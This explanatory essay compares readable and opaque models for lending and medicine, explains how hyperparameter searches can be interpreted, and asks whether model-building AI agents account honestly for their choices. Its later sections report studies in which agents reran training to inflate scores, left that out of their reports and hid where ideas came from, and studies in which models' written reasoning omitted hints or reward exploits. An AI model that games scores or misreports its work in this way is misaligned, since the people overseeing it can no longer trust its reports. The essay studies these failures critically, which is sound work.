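Elo ratings reflect how often one method beats another. These imply that boosted trees would beat the additive model on about 70% of tables, and that TabPFN-3.5 would beat it on nearly all of them. The last column better shows the size of the losses. Very roughly, boosted trees have 4% less error than the additive model, and TabPFN-3.5 has 15% less. If error means the distance from a perfect AUC of 1, an AUC of 0.80 for the additive model would correspond to about 0.81 for boosted trees and 0.83 for TabPFN-3.5. *TabArena* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, had already ranked additive models below tuned boosted trees.

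*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison for loans, covering 33 methods on 14 data sets. TabPFN-3, the predecessor of TabPFN-3.5, had an average AUC of 0.764, against 0.750 for the best boosted trees. On six other large data sets, in which 15% of borrowers defaulted, TabPFN-3 scored 0.783, boosted trees 0.770 and logistic regression 0.716. This means that, in every hundred pairs of one defaulter and one borrower who repaid, logistic regression would rank about seven more pairs in the wrong order than TabPFN-3. When the researchers removed defaulters until they made up only 0.25% of borrowers, logistic regression did slightly better than boosted trees, but TabPFN-3 still led.

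They did not test an additive model. Judging by TabArena, it would probably have come between logistic regression and boosted trees.

A lender with a fixed limit of 8% needs accurate default probabilities as well as a correct ranking of borrowers. TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate on all 14 data sets, by an average of 1.4 percentage points, while logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. Baesens and colleagues note that a lender can correct such a bias afterwards.

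Foundation models do not always perform best. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), boosted trees scored 0.819 on the hospital data set MIMIC and TabPFN-3 scored 0.792. Prior Labs acknowledges that ordinary tuned neural networks still do best on very large tables, and when the test cases come from a later period or from a group missing from the training data. The limitation on later cases matters to lenders, who always use old loans to make predictions about new applicants.

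These benchmarks don't fully test Rudin's claim, because nobody read the models, found faults in the data and tried again. For loan data with more than 99 variables, Baesens and colleagues merged the variables into at most 99 mathematical combinations, which would make even logistic regression hard to read. But correcting the data and trying again might improve an opaque model too. Crook and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would give both approaches the same time and expertise.

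Her claim that there is often no significant difference still fits the Florida data. It now looks too strong as a general statement about tabular data, although the typical loss from using a good additive model instead of boosted trees is small.

### Images, text and sensors

A single pixel or heart-monitor reading means nothing by itself, so a rule list or a set of curves built on such inputs would be useless. Specialists can first measure something meaningful, such as the interval between heartbeats, and put that into a points score, but the score will miss any pattern they did not think to measure. Some patterns are also hard to describe. People recognise faces easily, for example, but cannot write down how they do it. Crook and colleagues point out that researchers spent decades designing such measurements for images and language, and that deep learning then did much better.

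Rudin's answer for images is a network that is readable in part. A prototype network, which she helped to develop, classifies a photograph of a bird like this:

1. During training, it selects parts of the training photographs as prototypes, such as the head of a particular kind of sparrow.
2. It compares parts of the new photograph with each prototype and gives each match a similarity score.
3. It adds up the weighted scores for each species and picks the species with the highest total.

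The matches are part of the calculation, so they are not a post-hoc explanation. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. Prototypes could also expose some faults. She describes a network for diagnosing chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. If a prototype network did this, a doctor might find the word among its prototypes.

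However, deep layers still calculate the similarity, and a viewer cannot tell whether two patches matched because of colour, texture or something she can't see. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that image compression, which people barely notice, could change the similarity scores.

Concept-bottleneck networks, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in 2020, base their predictions on named concepts instead of image patches. Given a knee X-ray, a deep network estimates concepts that doctors use, such as whether there are bone spurs. A simpler model then predicts the severity of the disease from those concepts alone. If a doctor sees that the network is wrong about the bone spurs, she can correct that answer and get a new severity estimate. The main drawback is that people have to label the concepts in the training images.

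The lender could use the same design for customers' bank transactions. A deep network would estimate concepts such as "has a regular salary" and "gambles often", and a points score would combine them into an estimate of risk. The applicant could then dispute the claim that she gambles often.

But Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that concept estimates can carry information beyond the named concept, which the final step then uses, and that the obvious remedies do not fully prevent this. Suppose the lender's network returns 0.81 for men who gamble often and 0.83 for women who do. The final step could use that difference to treat men and women differently, while the explanation mentioned only gambling. Rounding every estimate to yes or no would remove this signal. But 20 yes-or-no concepts have about a million possible combinations, so a network could still pass on other information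 through the pattern of answers.

An auditor can check whether the network's concept estimates contain information besides the concepts by having people label the concepts for a sample of customers and refitting the final step to their labels. If the network's estimates predict default better than the correct labels do, they must contain such information.

### Misreading, proxies and effort

People can misunderstand a model even when they can read it. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing the formula sometimes made people worse at correcting an obvious mistake. Readers may also mistake a predictor for a cause. The lender's score takes off a point for long-standing customers, but staying with the same bank may not help anyone repay. Angelino and colleagues warn that their rule lists only predict and should not guide policy. Size can also make any format hard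 to follow, as in the hospital readmissions model with over 4,000 terms.

Readable models can use proxies for protected traits, or the traits themselves. One of the earliest points scores, published in 1928 to predict which prisoners would violate parole, counted being a "recent immigrant" against them. The lender's point for less than two years in a job might count more often against women who have returned to work after having children. But readability makes such problems easier to investigate. A regulator can see the item, compare how often it counts against men and women, and ask the lender to measure how much accuracy the model would lose without it.

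Building a good readable model also takes skill and time. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding items by hand before an optimisation program helped him finish. Many organisations have no one trained to build such models. Readable models are also less profitable, because a company that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell a four-line model that anyone can copy.

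Companies may say that publishing a model would let people game it. Rudin replies that people should be able to improve a well-designed credit score only by becoming better borrowers. This is true of paying off debt, but less so of the lender's item for recent credit applications, which someone could avoid by waiting before applying again.

### Where the evidence supports a requirement

The case for requiring readable models is strongest for bail, parole and similar decisions based on a short criminal record. In the Florida data, the complicated models were no more accurate than a model written in four lines of text. Requiring a published, readable model would therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, and defendants could check the result and dispute it.

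The choice is harder in credit, because a less accurate model harms applicants as well as lenders by refusing more people who would have repaid. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. She also offers a weaker rule that would require companies to report how accurate readable alternatives are. For lenders, the evidence supports a rule between the two, much like the one Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose for banks. Lenders would use a readable model by default, but one could use a network if it did better on later loans by a margin the regulator had set in advance. A lender that wanted to keep its network might put little effort into the readable model, so the regulator could let outside researchers try to build a better one from the same data.

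For medical predictions from tables of test results and patient histories, a hospital should not give up a large gain in accuracy just for a model that doctors can read. It should still build the readable model to look for faults like the asthma pattern.

The evidence does not support a similar requirement for scans, runway images or free text. Readable designs for these inputs still rely on a deep network for the hardest part of the task, and the prototypes or concepts they display can mislead. Regulators would do better to require tests under varied conditions and, where possible, a person who can check the output against the image.

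## How can the choices of an automated model search be explained?

A search program may have chosen the lender's model, whether that model is an easily checked points score or an opaque deep network. A supervisor can then ask why the program picked these settings over others. This is easier to answer than why a network refused an applicant, because a search follows a short procedure and can record every step. Explaining why the chosen settings work well is harder.

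### One search, step by step

Bayesian optimisation is one of the leading methods for choosing hyperparameters. Suppose the lender uses it to choose a learning rate, which controls how far training shifts the weights at each step, and a depth, meaning the number of layers. The engineer sets the search space, perhaps learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1 and depths from one to eight. She also keeps some old loans out of training, half of which ended in default, to score the candidates on. The program then works like this:

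1. It trains a few networks with settings spread across the search space and scores each one on the held-out loans.
2. It fits a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the score for any settings and gives a margin of error.
3. It uses the surrogate to compare thousands of untried settings and picks the most promising.
4. It trains a network with those settings, scores it and adds the result to the search record.
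5. It refits the surrogate and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the computing budget runs out, then returns the settings with the best score.

The most promising settings are not always those with the highest predicted score. A common rule is to pick the settings λ with the largest expected improvement:

EI(λ) = average of max(0, score(λ) − best score so far)

The average weights each possible score by the probability the surrogate assigns to it. Suppose the best network so far classifies 86% of the held-out loans correctly. The surrogate predicts 86.5% for one candidate, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and 85.5% for another, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the possible scores follow a bell curve, the expected improvement is 0.54 points for the first candidate and 0.96 for the second. The program therefore trains the second, because its larger standard deviation makes a large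 gain more likely. If a supervisor asks why the program spent a day training such an odd network, the correct answer may be that the surrogate's prediction for it was very uncertain.

Some programs also save computing time by stopping weak candidates before they finish training. The search record needs to show where this happened, since a network that learns slowly might have been selected if it had finished training.

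### What "it scored highest" explains

The program chose the winning settings because they scored highest on the held-out loans. This explanation is completely faithful, and an auditor can check it by sorting the search record. She could also repeat the search with the same loans, code and random numbers. Nobody can explain the network's estimate of 11% as simply and completely.

The explanation still leaves out why these settings beat the others. This is hard to explain because settings affect the score and each other in complicated ways, according to *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025). For example, a low learning rate might be useless in a short training run but excellent in a long one.

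Part of the winner's score may also be luck. Paterakis and colleagues warn that testing many configurations can make the winner's score too optimistic. If 200 networks would each be right about 85% of the time in the long run, chance would typically move each network's score on 2,000 held-out loans by about 0.8 percentage points. If luck affected each network independently, the best of the 200 would score about 87%. Real candidates make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but the lender should still test the winner on loans that the search never used.

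### What AutoML users ask for

AutoML tools produce a lot of information about their own operation that users never see. In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Weisz and colleagues (2020) expected that revealing this information would increase users' trust, and they ranked kinds of information by how much each mattered to that trust. But people can trust a tool for bad reasons, so the ranking cannot show which information would help them recognize a badly designed search.

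Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Whither AutoML?* that the earlier study used university students and hypothetical tasks. They instead interviewed 16 people who had used AutoML in their work, including a data scientist who built credit scores. Of eight qualities rated on a five-point scale, transparency had the lowest average (2.8) and ease of use the highest (4.4). Transparency was rated 2.2 for tools from the big cloud companies and 3.6 for open-source tools. The sample is small, and commercial tools may have changed since the interviews ended in March 2020.

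Many of the 16 users repeated the tool's work by hand to understand and verify its results. Seven, including the credit specialist, had to explain their results to other people and wrote documents or slides to do so. One user converted a model into a list of if-else rules to make it more predictable and easier to interpret. Another valued the tool's reports as a record of how people had built the model, because a successor could see "all the history" if he left.

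Paterakis and colleagues checked which of 19 questions about the learning process nine AutoML tools could answer. Most reported which model they had chosen and how well it scored. None showed which hyperparameters mattered most, how changing one would affect the score, or how the search had moved through the search space. The lender could therefore learn from a typical tool that the chosen model had four layers and was 90% accurate, but not whether the number of layers affected the accuracy. Several of the researchers work for JADBio, whose own tool was among the nine and also failed to answer these three questions.

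More explanation of this kind would not help everyone. Paterakis and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people with varied expertise used an AutoML system with built-in explanations. Only the machine-learning experts benefited from explanations of the learning process, while the domain experts preferred a simple model that approximated the final one. The methods below are therefore mainly for the lender's engineers and the specialists who check their work.

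### Dividing the gain among the settings

Ablation starts with a default configuration and changes its settings to the winner's to see how much each change helps. Suppose the lender's software comes with a default learning rate and depth, and the search changed both. The engineer trains the two mixed versions as well:

| Learning rate | Depth | Accuracy on held-out loans |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Default | 80% |
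| Winner's | Default | 86% |
| Default | Winner's | 82% |
| Winner's | Winner's | 90% |

Early ablation methods changed the settings one after another, so the credit each setting received depended on the order. Suppose an engineer gains ten points by changing both the learning rate and the depth. If she changes the learning rate first, it gets credit for six points and depth gets four. If she changes depth first, depth gets two points and the learning rate gets eight. Wever and colleagues use the Shapley value, which averages over both orders and gives seven points to the learning rate and three to depth.

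They also calculate how much the settings gain from being changed together:

interaction = 90 − 86 − 82 + 80 = 2

Switching only the learning rate to the winner's value adds six points, and switching only the depth adds two. The other two points appear only when both change, and the Shapley value splits them equally, giving the learning rate seven points and the depth three. A negative interaction would mean that the gains from the two changes partly overlap.

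These shares are not enough to answer every question about the winning network. A supervisor might ask whether the lender could go back to the default depth, which would make the network smaller. That change would lower accuracy by four points, from 90% to 86%, even though depth's share of the gain is only three points.

Small effects may also be noise, because a network's accuracy changes slightly each time an engineer trains it from new random weights. If each figure in the table had a standard deviation of one point, the interaction would have a standard deviation of two points, as large as the interaction itself. The engineer would need to train each version several times before claiming that the two settings work especially well together.

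The choice of default also affects the explanation. If the software's default learning rate had matched the winning network's, the starting accuracy would have been 86% and depth would get credit for the whole four-point gain, even though the winning network would be the same. A lender could choose a bad default to make its search look important, so it should state which default it used and why.

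### How much the score varies

Functional ANOVA, which Frank Hutter and colleagues applied to hyperparameters in 2014, does not need a default. It asks how much of the variation in scores across the search space comes from each setting. It writes the score as an average plus separate effects:

score = average + effect of learning rate + effect of depth + effect of the combination

It then calculates the variance of each effect, which measures how widely the effect's values spread. If the four networks in the table are equally likely, the learning rate accounts for 83% of the variance.

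Now suppose the engineer had also allowed a learning rate so high that training always fails, leaving the network at 50% accuracy whatever its depth. The result changes dramatically:

| Search space | Learning rate | Depth | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four networks above | 83% | 15% | 2% |
| The same, plus a learning rate that always fails | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Depth now seems almost irrelevant, although the winner is the same and still needs its depth to reach 90%. Both results are correct for their own search space. A large share means that a setting can help or harm a lot, so the setting should be chosen carefully, but it does not show that the search improved the setting.

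Functional ANOVA can help justify a search space. Paterakis and colleagues describe a project that applied it to 100 datasets, found the most influential settings for three kinds of model, and worked out which values were worth trying. An engineer who left a setting out of her search could cite this kind of evidence to show that the setting rarely matters. But a setting that rarely matters elsewhere might still matter for the lender's loans.

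### Three questions about the same settings

HyperSHAP brings several of these methods together. Wever and colleagues treat the hyperparameters as the players in a game and give every group of them a value, so that the Shapley value can divide the total. The three main games differ only in the value they give to a group S:

- Ablation: the score when the settings in S have the winner's values and the rest have their defaults.
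- Sensitivity: the variance of the score when the settings in S vary at random and the rest have their defaults.
- Tunability: the best score that anyone could get by tuning the settings in S and leaving the rest at their defaults.

Sensitivity is closely related to functional ANOVA. Wever and colleagues show the weakness of sensitivity with an artificial problem in which each of two settings adds one point when set to its best value. If the first setting has two values and the second has ten, their sensitivity scores are 0.25 and 0.09, because a random choice rarely hits the best of ten values. Tunability gives each setting one point, the amount a user would gain by tuning it. If the default configuration is already the best, both tunability scores are zero, but the sensitivity scores stay the same.

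Ablation and tunability can also disagree, because ablation describes the changes the search made, while tunability describes how much it could have gained by changing each setting. In the lender's example, the winner's depth adds only two points at the default learning rate, but another depth might suit that rate better and reach 84%. If tuning the learning rate alone still reaches at most 86%, and tuning both reaches at most 90%, then tunability is six points for the learning rate and four for depth, with no interaction.

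Wever and colleagues found a more striking difference for a transformer trained on text. Ablation attributed most of the improvement to the initial learning rate. Tunability attributed equal shares to the learning rate and momentum, a setting that keeps training moving in the direction of its recent steps, and showed a negative interaction between the two. Tuning momentum instead of the learning rate could have produced a similar improvement. An engineer who saw only the ablation might wrongly tell a supervisor that this learning rate was essential.

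A fourth game, optimiser bias, tests the search program itself by comparing its results with the best that any of several search methods found for each group of settings. Wever and colleagues tried it on two deliberately handicapped programs. One tuned every setting separately, and the game showed that it was missing interactions between settings. The other could not change weight decay, a setting that discourages large weights, and the game showed a loss connected with that setting. A supervisor could use the game to check whether a lender's program had searched competently, though only within the search space that the lender chose.

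### Are the explanations short enough to read?

When there are many settings, any combination of them could interact, so a full account would be enormous. Wever and colleagues report that interactions among more than three settings add little. In their test, an account limited to single settings, pairs and groups of three reproduced the values of the full game almost perfectly.

That finding is encouraging, but such an account can still be long. One of the benchmarks has seven hyperparameters, which give 7 single effects, 21 pairs and 35 groups of three, or 63 numbers. An engineer would probably look at the seven Shapley values and a few large interactions. The finding may also be too optimistic, because at least three of the four benchmarks use a surrogate to predict scores instead of training the models. A surrogate may smooth out complicated interactions that real training would produce.

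Wever and colleagues also tested whether the explanations were useful. They picked the two most important hyperparameters according to each method, then ran a new search that tuned only those two. Searches based on HyperSHAP found better configurations than those based on functional ANOVA, and tunability did better than sensitivity. The test favored tunability because tunability measures the benefit of tuning, but it still shows that tunability rankings can save an engineer work.

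### Curves and formulas

The methods so far measure how much a setting matters but don't show which values are good. A partial dependence plot does this with a curve of the predicted score at each value of the setting. To draw one for the learning rate, a program fixes the learning rate, averages the surrogate's predicted scores over many values of the other settings, and repeats this for other learning rates.

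The curve may be wrong where the search ran few trials. Bayesian optimisation concentrates on settings that seem promising, so the record might contain 150 trials with learning rates near 0.001 and only two above 0.03. In 2021 Julia Moosbauer and colleagues added a band around the curve to show how uncertain the surrogate is. They also divided the search space into regions to find those where the curve is more reliable. If the curve shows 70% accuracy at a learning rate of 0.05 but the band runs from 50% to 90%, the lender has little evidence that this learning rate is bad.

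Dividing the space can also help when an average hides opposite effects. If a high learning rate helps shallow networks and harms deep ones, the average curve for all networks could be flat, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the learning rate makes no difference.

Sarah Segel and colleagues proposed replacing the curve with a formula in 2023. Their method uses symbolic regression, in which a program looks for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. For the lender it might find

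accuracy ≈ 88 − 6 × (log₁₀(learning rate) + 3)²

The formula predicts 88% accuracy at a learning rate of 0.001, and 82% at either 0.01 or 0.0001. An engineer can see at once which learning rate is best and how much accuracy a wrong choice would lose. She can also ask for a shorter formula, which is easier to read but may fit less well.

Segel and colleagues found that the uneven spread of trials distorted formulas fitted directly to the search record. Fitting the formulas to the surrogate's predictions worked better. However, each formula then approximates a surrogate that itself approximates the real scores, so errors could enter at either stage.

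### When the explanation describes the surrogate

HyperSHAP also relies on surrogates, mainly to reduce computation. Ablation needs four trained networks for two settings and 128 for seven, and it would need 16,384 for the 14 settings that Ferreira and colleagues tuned. Tunability needs even more computation because it requires a separate search for each group of settings. A surrogate can predict a score in a fraction of a second, so Wever and colleagues use one to simulate these searches, with 10,000 random configurations. The explanations were unstable when they used 1,000 or fewer.

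Simulating more configurations makes the explanation a better description of the surrogate, but the surrogate's own accuracy depends on how many real networks the lender trained. Wever and colleagues examined the surrogate inside SMAC, a Bayesian optimisation program, at several points during a search of about 6,000 trials. The surrogate identified the most important hyperparameters early, but needed many more trials to get their interactions right. The lender's search had only a few hundred trials, so its engineers could be more confident in a claim that the learning rate matters most than in a claim about how it interacts with depth.

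An engineer can test the claims that matter by training a few more networks. If the surrogate model implies that the default depth would lower the score by four points, the engineer can train the winning network at that depth and compare the scores. This would take far less computing than the original search and would give a supervisor evidence about actual networks. Nubank's large transformer would be harder to test this way because one training run took a week.

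### Explaining a network's structure

Neural architecture search needs another approach, because a network's structure is not a short list of settings. Two networks can have the same layers but connect them differently. In 2021 Binxin Ru and colleagues described a form of Bayesian optimisation that links recurring parts of a structure to accuracy:

1. It represents each network as a diagram, with a point for each operation and arrows that show where its output goes.
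2. It counts the small patterns in each diagram, starting with single operations and then including their neighbours.
3. It fits a surrogate that predicts accuracy from these counts.
4. It calculates how the predicted accuracy would change if each pattern appeared more often.

Suppose the lender's program searched over structures and found that accuracy tends to be higher when a connection carries data past a layer unchanged. Besides reporting that the chosen model scored highest, the lender could then point out that it has such a connection, as do other good candidates, and that weak candidates usually lack one.

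The pattern may not be the cause, though. If the program mostly tried these connections in deeper networks, the depth might be responsible. Ru and colleagues showed that the patterns could guide the design of new networks, which is better evidence than a correlation in the original search. The lender could test this more directly by removing the connection from the winning network, retraining it and comparing the scores over several runs.

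The explanation is also limited to patterns that the search space allows, so it cannot show whether a decision tree would have done better than any of the networks.

### When past data guide the choice

Some AutoML tools use results from earlier datasets to choose a method for a new one. They summarise each dataset in a few numbers, such as its size and how spread out its values are, and train a recommender to predict which method will suit data with those properties. A tool might recommend a learning rate to the lender because that rate worked on another bank's loans.

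*Explaining AutoClustering* studies systems that recommend methods for clustering, which means grouping data without correct answers to learn from. In one example, a recommender suggests DBSCAN, a method that looks for dense regions, for data on shoppers' movements. The paper uses SHAP to estimate how much each property of the data contributed to this recommendation. The largest contribution, 0.24, comes from a measure of how strongly the data form clusters. Kurtosis, which reflects how often extreme values occur, contributes 0.12.

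Kurtosis has only a minor effect on this recommendation, but it appears in one of the recommender's five most influential rules overall. According to the paper, it probably should not, because kurtosis is a poor indicator of whether the data contain dense regions. The explanation therefore exposes a possible fault in the recommender, but someone would still have to run DBSCAN and examine the groups to find out whether the algorithm suits the shoppers' data.

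### From the settings to a refusal

None of these methods explains why the lender refused the woman's loan application. Hyperparameters control how a network learns, but what it learns also depends on the loans it is trained on and its random starting weights, so hyperparameters alone cannot explain the refusal. Wever and colleagues warn that organisations could misuse explanations to justify questionable actions. A lender might do this by presenting a chart of important hyperparameters as an explanation of its lending decisions.

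The search does make it easier to follow the advice of Freiesleben and colleagues and tell the applicant whether equally good models give her different results. Without training any new networks, the lender could run her file through the ten highest-scoring candidates, after setting each one's approval cutoff so that it approves the same share of applicants. This check takes seconds, but the lender can do it only if its program saved the trained networks as well as their scores.

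## Can AI agents that build models account for their choices?

A program that tunes hyperparameters follows a short procedure, so an engineer can say exactly why it tried each candidate. With an AI agent, a language model decides what to try next, and nobody can fully interpret the network behind those decisions. But unlike the older programs, an agent writes down reasons for its choices.

Suppose the lender gives an agent its file of old loans and tells it to build the model that best predicts default. The agent would typically work like this:

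1. It reads the instructions, looks through the data and writes a plan.
2. It writes training code and runs it.
3. It reads the score and any error messages.
4. It writes some reasoning about what to change, edits the code and runs it again.
5. When it runs out of time or ideas, it picks a model and writes a report.

After an agent builds a model for a lender, the lender has the code, a log of the runs, and the agent's reasoning and report. An engineer who reads the code might discover that the agent threw out every applicant with a missing income, but not why. The log shows what the agent tried and in what order, if separate software keeps it and the agent cannot edit it. The agent gives its reasons only in the reasoning and the report, which are also the most prone to error.

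### Does written reasoning reveal what influenced an answer?

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit it, but in most of the settings their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. This is a concern for model building because the agent spends nearly all its time trying to raise a score.

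Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, and got higher figures.

| What the hint claimed | How often the reasoning acknowledged it, when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert favours this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data labels give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
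| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The average was about 70%, and individual models ranged from 40% to 90%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment explain the difference. Scoring the same reasoning another way raised the average to 83%, so the percentages depend heavily on the scoring method.

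The models were least likely to acknowledge being influenced by reminders of their earlier choices. This figure, the lowest in the table, may matter most for agents, because an agent constantly sees such reminders in its own notes.

The models also mentioned the hints far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers (roughly 88% versus 29%). Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompts told the models to select exactly one answer, which may have encouraged replies too short to mention anything else. Either way, the lender should keep the agent's reasoning as well as its report.

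Some researchers think these tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. Agents' reasoning should therefore tend to be faithful, since they could hardly plan a week of experiments without writing anything down. But the paper also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. An agent might choose a deep network at the start and still write two pages comparing it with a points score.

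### Changing the prompt to find the cause

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge an explanation by whether it helps predict what a model will do when the prompt changes. In one case, the model Gemma 3 read a short piece of code that picks a random number, and it gave the wrong range for that number in 26 of 30 attempts. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", although it did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had misled it.

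An AI investigator finds such cases and runs 5 to 15 experiments on each, for about $1–2 in total. In another case, worrying for anyone who lets an agent handle data, a model converting a user's code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. The investigator traced this to a strong habit of plotting sine waves in MATLAB, because the same thing happened with other MATLAB requests but never with two other languages.

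Karvonen and colleagues studied models that reason in writing before they answer and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict from the reasoning. Tools that read a network's activations, including the natural language autoencoders Anthropic uses in its audits, did not improve the predictions.

### A search program that gives reasons

*Large Language Models as a Universal Searcher for Open-World Automated Machine Learning* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model in place of a conventional search program. A string of digits represents each candidate design, with each digit standing for one choice, such as a type of layer or a learning rate. The search starts with five random candidates. At each later step, other software proposes a pool of new candidates, and the language model uses the scores so far to pick one. The system trains that candidate briefly and adds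 its score to the history. On a test of how well image generators follow instructions, the search found a design that scored 0.91, while an older method searching the same options reached 0.84.

To find out how such a searcher decides, Hu and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B to write out its reasoning before each pick. They rewarded it both for picking the best candidate and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. A model could therefore earn the full reward by making a good pick and writing correctly formatted reasoning unrelated to it.

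The researchers then collected the reasoning from 2,500 steps on each of two tasks and had another language model sort it into six types. Early on, the searching model mostly wrote about making small changes to a candidate that had done well. Later in a search, it wrote more about particular digits in particular positions, or combinations of them. This analysis shows only what the searching model wrote. Neither the analysis nor the reward tests whether the reasons were faithful, though Hu and colleagues present the results as a view of that model's internal decision-making.

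The reasons also come from Qwen, a different model from LLaMA-3.1-8B, which ran the main searches and gives no reasons. Hu and colleagues call Qwen a "faithful proxy" because it searches about equally well. On one image benchmark, the designs Qwen chose were 73.1% accurate and LLaMA's were 73.0%. But similar accuracy doesn't show that the two models chose their designs for the same reasons.

Testing a model's stated reason for a choice would take little work. Suppose the model writes that it picked a candidate because a 3 in the fifth position goes with high scores. An engineer can check the history to see whether that is true. To find out whether the pattern affected the choice, she could edit the scores to remove it and see whether the model still picks the same candidate.

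### When an agent reports its own results

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave two agents, one running on Anthropic's Fable 5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each to invent a better way of training a language model. It compared their methods with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how slowly Sol's method trained. Fable's method brought no improvement.

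The agents' reports made their work look better than it was. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which raised the chance of getting a good score by luck. The transcripts show that both recognised this would falsely inflate their scores, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

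Both reports also described in detail new mechanisms that did little, and barely credited earlier work that the agents' reasoning showed they had used. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably seen in training. Astra searched the starting code for the method's name but never acknowledged in its report where the idea came from. Owen and Bye leave open how intentional the misleading claims were.

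In all these cases, the transcripts showed what the reports left out. An agent's reasoning can therefore be good evidence against it, but is much weaker evidence in its favour, because a model's reasoning often omits what influenced it.

Other agents have reported their work more honestly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but an author of each original paper rejected the result, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

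When Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the logs and code, they found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. The agents dropped attractive claims that failed their tests and provided a single script that reproduces every result. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check its helpers, caught all five errors.

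The agents still made bad choices, and the logs show how. One planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three approaches, but tried the first, got some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. The other tested a few possible warning signs that a model's data had changed, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signs existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". The lender's agent might likewise report truthfully that it rejected points scores after one quick trial, which would be a faithful explanation of a poor decision.

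An agent's honesty may depend as much on the task as on the model. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had inflated its score on Epoch's task, and it reported a negative result instead of inventing a positive one. Epoch had given the model a number to beat, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper that would satisfy reviewers. An instruction to build the most accurate credit model is closer to Epoch's task.

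### Two training methods discovered by software

People have less need of an agent's reasons if they can understand what it produced. Lion, a method for training neural networks, came from a search that gave no reasons at all. Xiangning Chen and colleagues, mostly at Google, published it in 2023. Their software started with a standard training method written as a short program, made random changes to the code and kept the versions that trained small networks best. The winning program included unnecessary steps, such as an arcsine, which the researchers deleted after finding that it worked as well without them. This is what remained, with the usual settings:

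c = 0.9m + 0.1g

w ← w − η × [sign(c) + λw]

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Here w is one of the network's weights, and g is its gradient, which is positive if increasing the weight would increase the error. m is the running average of past gradients, η is the learning rate, and λ sets how strongly the method pulls weights towards zero. Suppose m is 0.5 and the new gradient is −2. Then c is 0.25, so sign(c) is +1 and the update lowers the weight. The new gradient alone would have raised the weight, but the past gradients outweigh it.

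Anyone who knows some algebra can work out how Lion behaves. Apart from the pull towards zero, it moves every weight by the same amount, however small the gradient. These steps are usually larger than the standard method's, so Lion needs a lower learning rate. The pull also limits how large a weight can grow. If sign(c) keeps pushing a weight up, the pull cancels the push when the weight reaches 1/λ, which is 10 if λ is 0.1. Later in 2023 Lizhang Chen and colleagues proved that Lion in effect minimises the error while keeping every weight within this limit. Their proof does not explain why Lion trains some networks better than the standard method.

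Google DeepMind's discovered rule for reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, is much harder to understand. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2025, and it beat the human-designed rules on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. A human-designed rule might raise the estimated value of a move that earned more than expected. The discovered rule is a neural network that takes in a game-playing program's recent actions, predictions and rewards, and outputs targets for the program's behaviour and predictions. The researchers trained this network so that programs that learned from it would earn more reward.

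The researchers could still study the rule by observing its behavior. They had left some of the program's predictions without a fixed meaning, and found that these often changed sharply just before large rewards. By altering predictions and checking how the targets changed, they also showed that the rule uses later predictions to correct earlier ones, as many human-designed rules do. But nobody has reduced the rule to a few lines from which a person could derive a limit like Lion's.

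Both searches rewarded performance, but their results differed in how well people could understand them, mainly because one search looked through short programs and the other adjusted the weights of a network. Restricting a search to short programs may exclude a good rule that a network could use but no short program could express. The lender faces the same choice of search space before its agent starts. If it tells the agent to produce a points score, the refused applicant can check her result by hand, even if the agent's report is worthless.

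### Logs that the agent does not control

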